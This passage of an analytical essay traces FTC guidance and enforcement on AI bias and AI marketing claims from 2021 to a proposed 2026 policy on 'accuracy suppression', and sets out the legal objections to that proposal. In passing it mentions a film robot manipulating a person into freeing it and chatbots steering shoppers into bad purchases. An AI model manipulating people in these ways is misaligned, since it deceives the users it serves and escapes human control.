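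Atleson linked to Jillson's post as earlier FTC guidance that had "focused on fairness and equity" but had also told companies not to overpromise. That warning, one of Jillson's seven recommendations, became the main subject of Atleson's post. Bias was a secondary topic. Atleson wrote that a company whose product "yields biased results" could not simply blame an outside developer or say that the technology was a black box.

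Cooley's *FTC Warns to Keep Your AI Claims in Check* (2023) contrasts the FTC's earlier concern about biased tools with its new demand that products "work as advertised". Atleson worked on advertising and Jillson on privacy, which may explain part of this change. Companies were also making many more claims about AI by then. Concern about such claims was not new, as Slaughter had cited a finding in 2020 that 40% of European start-ups classified as AI companies did not really fit the description.

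Atleson then turned to generative AI, software that produces text, images or speech. Holland & Knight's *The FTC Is Regulating AI* (2023) covers a post on chatbots, deepfakes and voice clones, whose main issue was whether a company could reasonably foresee that its product would help people deceive others. Smith had raised all three technologies in 2020 and suggested that developers control access to tools that impostors might use.

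"The Luring Test", published in May, discussed how companies might exploit people's trust in AI. It began with the film *Ex Machina*, in which a robot manipulates someone into freeing it. Slashdot's *America's FTC Warns Businesses Not to Use AI to Harm Consumers* reproduced a passage in which the FTC attorney said the agency was "focusing intensely" on companies' use of AI, including the new generative tools. If a chatbot steers a shopper towards a bad purchase, the shopper may have a good complaint under Section 5 without any evidence about race or sex.

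The FTC remained concerned about discrimination, however. On 25 April 2023, Khan and the heads of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the EEOC and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division pledged in a joint statement to use their existing powers against bias and other harms from automated systems. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *FTC, DOJ, CFPB and EEOC Release Joint Statement on Enforcement* (2023) names the signatories, including Rohit Chopra, by then the CFPB's director. In the CFPB's press release (2023), EEOC chair Charlotte Burrows promised to ensure that AI "does not become a high-tech pathway to discrimination".

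WilmerHale's *Four Federal Agencies Reaffirm Authority to Monitor Automated Systems for Unlawful Discrimination* (2023) said the statement "does not break any new ground". The statement gave the agencies no new powers, but their combined authority mattered for cases like Jillson's hiring example. The FTC could challenge a developer's false promise of unbiased decisions, and the EEOC could apply job discrimination law to the employer that used the tool.

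In the statement, the agencies also came closer than Jillson had to taking a position on unintended bias. National Law Review's *The Federal Trade Commission and Artificial Intelligence* paraphrases them as reminding industry that the FTC Act prohibits automated tools with discriminatory impacts.

### The removal of posts in 2025

In March 2025, two months into President Trump's second term, WIRED reported that the FTC had removed more than 300 posts from its website. According to Gizmodo's *Trump's FTC Deletes Blogs Critical of Amazon and Microsoft*, most of the posts dated from the Biden administration and Khan's time as chair. They included business guidance and material on the agency's privacy cases against large technology companies.

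WIRED reported in October that the FTC had removed more posts about AI. Common Dreams' *Trump FTC Deletes Lina Khan-Era Blog Posts* names "AI and the Risk of Consumer Harm" among them and says the administration gave no explanation. Not all of them were warnings. Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan's Thoughts on AI* describes another, "On Open-Weights Foundation Models", as a case for AI models that anyone can inspect. Without an explanation, it is hard to tell which parts of the old guidance the new leadership rejected, though the policy statement the FTC proposed in 2026 is more explicit.

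It is unclear whether Jillson's post was among those the FTC removed, or whether the page is online now. A copy of the full text dates from May 2024, before either round of removals. Common Dreams reports that the March removal covered four years' worth of business posts, a period that would include April 2021, when Jillson's post appeared. But the reports mostly concern Khan's time as chair, which began two months later.

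## Did enforcement follow, and does the FTC still take this view?

The FTC later brought cases that matched two of Jillson's warnings, one about biased systems and one about claims that a system has no bias. The agency still acts on false claims about AI, but its position on bias has changed substantially. Under a policy it proposed in July 2026, a company that adjusts an algorithm to even out results between groups without disclosing it may be deceiving people.

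### Rite Aid and IntelliVision

The case closest to the warning about biased systems is the one the FTC brought against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in December 2023. Between 2012 and 2020, Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of shops to look for people it suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. When the software matched a customer to a photo in its database, it alerted employees, who might follow the customer, search them or call the police. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches. Over five days, a single database entry set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 shops across the country. Employees also stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match.

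According to the FTC, false matches were more likely in areas where Black or Asian residents were the largest group than in areas where white residents were. The agency charged Rite Aid with unfairness for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Rite Aid had allegedly not tested the software's accuracy before using it, had fed it poor-quality photos and had not tracked how often it was wrong. The FTC also alleged a breach of a 2010 data security order, but did not bring a separate count for discrimination. A shopper wrongly accused of theft is injured whatever their race, so the FTC could make its case without proving that unequal error rates are unfair in themselves.

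The commissioners approved the case 3–0. The order banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years and made it delete the photos and any algorithms built from them, as Everalbum had to do. The case is consistent with Jillson's advice on testing, but there is little sign that the post led to it. Rite Aid had stopped using the system before the post appeared, and the complaint does not cite the post.

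The FTC's December 2024 case against IntelliVision closely resembles Jillson's example of the "100% unbiased" hiring tool. IntelliVision advertised facial recognition software with "zero gender or racial bias". The FTC alleged that the company lacked evidence for this claim, and that government tests had found error rates that varied with people's sex and region of birth. It also alleged that IntelliVision claimed to have trained the software on millions of faces when it had used images of about 100,000 people. All the charges were for deception. The vote was 5–0. The order, which became final in January 2025, bars the company from misrepresenting its software's accuracy or its performance across groups, and requires the company to have reliable test results before making such claims. This complaint does not cite the post either.

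Andrew Ferguson, then one of two Republican commissioners, voted for the case but wrote separately about the word "bias". He did not accept that software must have equal error rates for every race and sex to count as unbiased. He thought that the FTC could leave that question open, and that IntelliVision should have told its customers if it meant something other than equal error rates. A commissioner can therefore support this kind of case without sharing Jillson's wider concern about unequal results.

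Neither order included a payment. The *AMG Capital* decision, issued three days after Jillson's post, had made refunds harder to obtain. That weakened the threat at the end of the post, at least for companies outside lending. In lending cases, the FTC can also seek money under ECOA, as it did in 2022 against a group of car dealers.

### Can discrimination be "unfair"?

In October 2022 the FTC accused Passport Automotive, a dealership group near Washington, DC, of charging Black customers about $291 more, and Latino customers about $235 more, in interest than white customers. The company agreed to pay $3.38 million, which also covered allegations about hidden fees. The facts resembled those in Bronx Honda, but this time the FTC alleged that the discrimination was an unfair practice under Section 5 as well as a violation of ECOA.

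Lina Khan, joined by Slaughter and Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya, defended the new count by applying the statutory test for unfairness. A customer who pays more because of race loses money and cannot avoid a markup they don't know about, and it is hard to name a benefit to others that would justify the markup. Commissioner Christine Wilson, a Republican, objected to the count, and no judge resolved the disagreement because Passport settled.

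The best argument for Khan's reading is that Congress wrote the unfairness test in general terms and made no exception for harms that other laws also cover. Section 5 does not mention data security either, yet in 2015 a federal appeals court let the FTC pursue an unfairness claim against the hotel company Wyndham over poor security.

The best argument against applying Section 5 to discrimination is that Congress has addressed discrimination in many statutes, each specifying the sector, the protected traits and the available defences. If Section 5 also applies, the FTC can pursue almost any business for discrimination without those limits.

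A federal judge in Texas accepted a version of this argument in September 2023. The year before, the CFPB had told its examiners to treat discrimination as a possible unfair practice, including in products that ECOA does not cover, such as bank accounts. Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce sued, and the judge set the change aside. He held that such a large expansion of the bureau's power needed clear authorisation from Congress, and noted that the law creating the CFPB treats unfairness and discrimination as separate subjects.

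The ruling does not bind the FTC. The point about separate subjects is weaker against the FTC because the FTC Act has no comparable provisions on discrimination, but the point about expansion is stronger because the FTC's authority covers far more of the economy. Khan's reading is fairly persuasive for intentional discrimination like that alleged at Passport. It is much weaker for the case Jillson left open, in which an algorithm treats everyone by the same rule but produces unequal results, because the FTC would have to decide which gaps are injuries and which groups to compare, with no guidance from the statute.

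### The change of position

The first sign of the FTC's later approach came in its case against Rytr, which did not involve discrimination. In September 2024 the Commission voted 3–2 to accuse the company of giving customers the means to deceive people, because its AI writing tool could produce detailed product reviews that bore no relation to the user's experience. The order barred Rytr from offering a review-writing service. Commissioners Ferguson and Holyoak dissented. Ferguson argued that a tool with lawful uses should not be illegal just because someone might misuse it.

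Ferguson became chairman in January 2025. That July, the White House used its AI Action Plan to tell the FTC to reconsider past orders that might burden AI, as BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) notes. The Commission set aside the Rytr order on 22 December 2025, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026).

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The order required several agencies, including the FTC, to review pending cases that relied on the theory. It cannot repeal ECOA or change Section 5, and it does not govern private lawsuits or state laws. But it made an FTC case over the unintended discriminatory effects of a lending algorithm very unlikely.

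A second executive order, 14365, followed in December 2025. It directed the FTC to explain how Section 5 applies to state laws that require companies to alter the "truthful outputs" of AI models, and it singled out Colorado's AI Act.

Meanwhile, the FTC continued to bring cases about exaggerated claims. In April 2025 it acted against Workado, which advertised that its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98% accurate. Independent testing found it 53% accurate on general-purpose content, according to Law360's *FTC Requires Co. To Cease Inaccurate AI Detection Claims* (2025). Jillson's warning not to exaggerate what an algorithm can do would apply to that case.

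### The proposal of July 2026

On 1 July 2026, after a 2–0 vote, the FTC published the statement that the president had asked for, *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), and invited comments until the end of the month. The Federal Register still listed it as proposed at the end of August. Even if the Commission adopts it, it will not create new legal duties, but it carries more weight than a staff post because the commissioners voted on it.

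The FTC argues that AI companies have told the public, "explicitly and implicitly", that their systems aim for the best output that technology and resources allow. PPC Land lists some of the evidence, including Anthropic's description of its Claude model as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". The FTC also cites a figure that more than 90% of users do not check AI answers further. By this argument, if a company trains its model to pursue some other aim and hides this, users may pay for a product, or act on its advice, under a false impression.

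The FTC's proposal addresses deliberate design and does not cover factual errors caused by a model's technical limits. Its main example is a developer who secretly trains a model to correct what the developer sees as "historical injustices" in the facts.

The passage on Colorado is the one that connects to Jillson's subject. State lawmakers replaced the 2024 Act in May 2026 with a narrower law that takes effect in January 2027, but the FTC says the new law raises many of the same concerns. In text that Zweifel-Keegan quotes in *Consumers deserve the truth about AI systems*, the agency says a developer that could be liable for discriminatory outcomes might "suppress accuracy and interpose other objectives, such as so-called 'equity,'" and conceal the loss of accuracy. In the FTC's view, complying with state law would be no defence.

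According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC also objects that Colorado could hold developers liable for discrimination that results from their customers' use of a product. Ferguson made a similar complaint about the Rytr case, in which the FTC had blamed a toolmaker for what its users might do.

A company can avoid the problem by telling people what its system is designed to do. According to Arnold & Porter, the disclosure would have to be prominent and persistent enough to change what users expect, so a line in the terms of service would probably not be enough.

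### One hiring tool under both documents

With the same invented numbers for the hiring tool in Jillson's example, 100 men and 100 women apply, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women are capable. The tool recommends 60 men and 40 women, and 80 of those 100 people would do the job well.

A developer following the 2021 post tests the tool and notices the gap between men and women. The developer traces part of the gap to an input that lowers applicants' scores for career breaks, and removes that input. The new version recommends 50 men and 50 women, but only 78 of the 100 would do the job well. The developer doesn't disclose the change and still advertises a tool that finds "the best candidates".

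The developer has done roughly what Jillson asked. Under the 2026 proposal, it may have deceived its customers, who thought they were buying the best available prediction of job performance. The FTC's concern has some substance. Suppose the 78 are 42 men and 36 women. A capable woman now has a 90% chance of a recommendation and a capable man 70%, whereas both had 80% before. The developer opened this gap by closing another, and an employer might reasonably want to know that. It is less clear whether losing two good candidates in a hundred would matter enough to count as deception.

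Disclosure could satisfy both documents. The developer could state, on the page where employers read the recommendations, that the tool leaves out career breaks to narrow the gap between men and women and that this slightly reduces its accuracy. The developer would also have to drop any promise of "the best candidates" that contradicted the notice. Jillson recommended this kind of openness. Arnold & Porter doubt whether a vaguer notice, saying only that a system's outputs are designed to comply with anti-discrimination law, would be enough.

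But disclosure solves only the deception problem. If the developer kept the original version and openly told employers that it recommends fewer women, the FTC would have no reason to object under the 2026 proposal, because the developer hid nothing. Women would still lose interviews, and that injury is why Jillson warned about unfairness.

In other cases the two documents do not conflict. If the developer had trained the tool on ratings by managers who undervalued women, retraining it on actual job performance could narrow the gap and find better workers. Obermeyer and colleagues got a similar result with the hospital software when they had it predict health instead of cost. But a tool retrained on job performance would look less accurate to anyone who checked it against the managers' ratings. Zweifel-Keegan similarly notes that "accuracy" in the proposal could mean fidelity to the training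 data, even if the data are skewed, or fidelity to the world.

### The objections

Many of the comments dispute the FTC's assumption that fairness and accuracy conflict. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026), writing with the attorneys general of 19 other states and the District of Columbia, argued that adjustments to prevent discrimination do not reduce accuracy. That is too sweeping, as the career-break example shows. The attorneys general argued more persuasively that most people assume a product complies with the law. An employer who buys a hiring tool presumably wants one that won't lead to a discrimination claim, so avoiding one may not be a hidden aim.

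Proof is also a problem. The FTC's long-standing policy on deception requires it to find that a company made a claim, and Sayyed (2026) points out that an implied claim may need outside evidence of how reasonable consumers understood it. A few marketing phrases are weak evidence of what the whole industry has promised. The figure on fact-checking shows that people trust AI answers, not what they think a company has told them. The FTC would have a stronger case against a single company that had expressly promised accuracy. That case would look much like IntelliVision, with "accurate" in place of "unbiased". Ferguson was careful in IntelliVision not to settle what "bias" means, and "accuracy" needs the same care.

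Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), three digital rights groups, filed a joint comment that is mainly about free speech. They argue that a chatbot has no neutral, unaltered state that a developer could return it to. After its initial training on text, developers must train it further to answer questions usefully, often by having people choose between possible answers, and each stage involves human judgement. They say the First Amendment protects those judgements. They compare the proposal to a federal agency telling newspapers to change their editorial practices or print a disclaimer, and they see the references to "historical injustices" and "so-called 'equity'" as proof that the government is taking one side in a political debate.

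The FTC would probably reply, as Arnold & Porter suggest, that it is policing misleading commercial claims, not editorial judgement. The speech objection is strong for a chatbot that answers questions about history but weaker for a hiring tool, because an employer can compare the tool's scores with how recruits perform. The three groups say, however, that accuracy becomes harder to define for hiring tools too.

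Like the FTC, the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, dislikes state AI laws, but it opposes this part of the plan. In *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026), Spence Purnell and Adam Thierer count more than 1,800 pending AI bills, most of them in the states, and want Congress to set a national framework. They also warn the FTC against "algorithmic speech policing". Their criticism is harder to dismiss as a defence of Colorado's AI law because they agree with the FTC about the states.

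Writing for Free Press, a media and technology advocacy group, Jindia, Benavidez and Wood (2026) make the objection most relevant to Jillson's post. They argue that countering discrimination is not deceptive, and that the proposal is part of a wider effort to end disparate-impact liability. They cite the post in a footnote to support their statement that the FTC can address discrimination through ECOA, FCRA and Section 5. They are plainly right about ECOA, but the post is weak authority for Section 5 because it was staff guidance and the dispute over Passport was never resolved. They also quote Ferguson's own 2024 statement that Congress "has not given us power to regulate AI standing alone".

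The FTC's claim about state law is probably the weakest part of the proposal. The FTC concedes that the FTC Act does not expressly override state laws, but argues that Section 5 overrides those that conflict with it. The usual test for conflict is whether a company can obey both laws. A company often can, by the FTC's own account, because a developer may adjust its tool to comply with Colorado's law and tell customers that it has done so. Sayyed and the International Center for Law & Economics both raise versions of this objection. The FTC could still argue that state laws obstruct the purpose of Section 5 by pushing companies towards changes that are hard to disclose fully, but only a court or Congress can decide that federal law overrides Colorado's.
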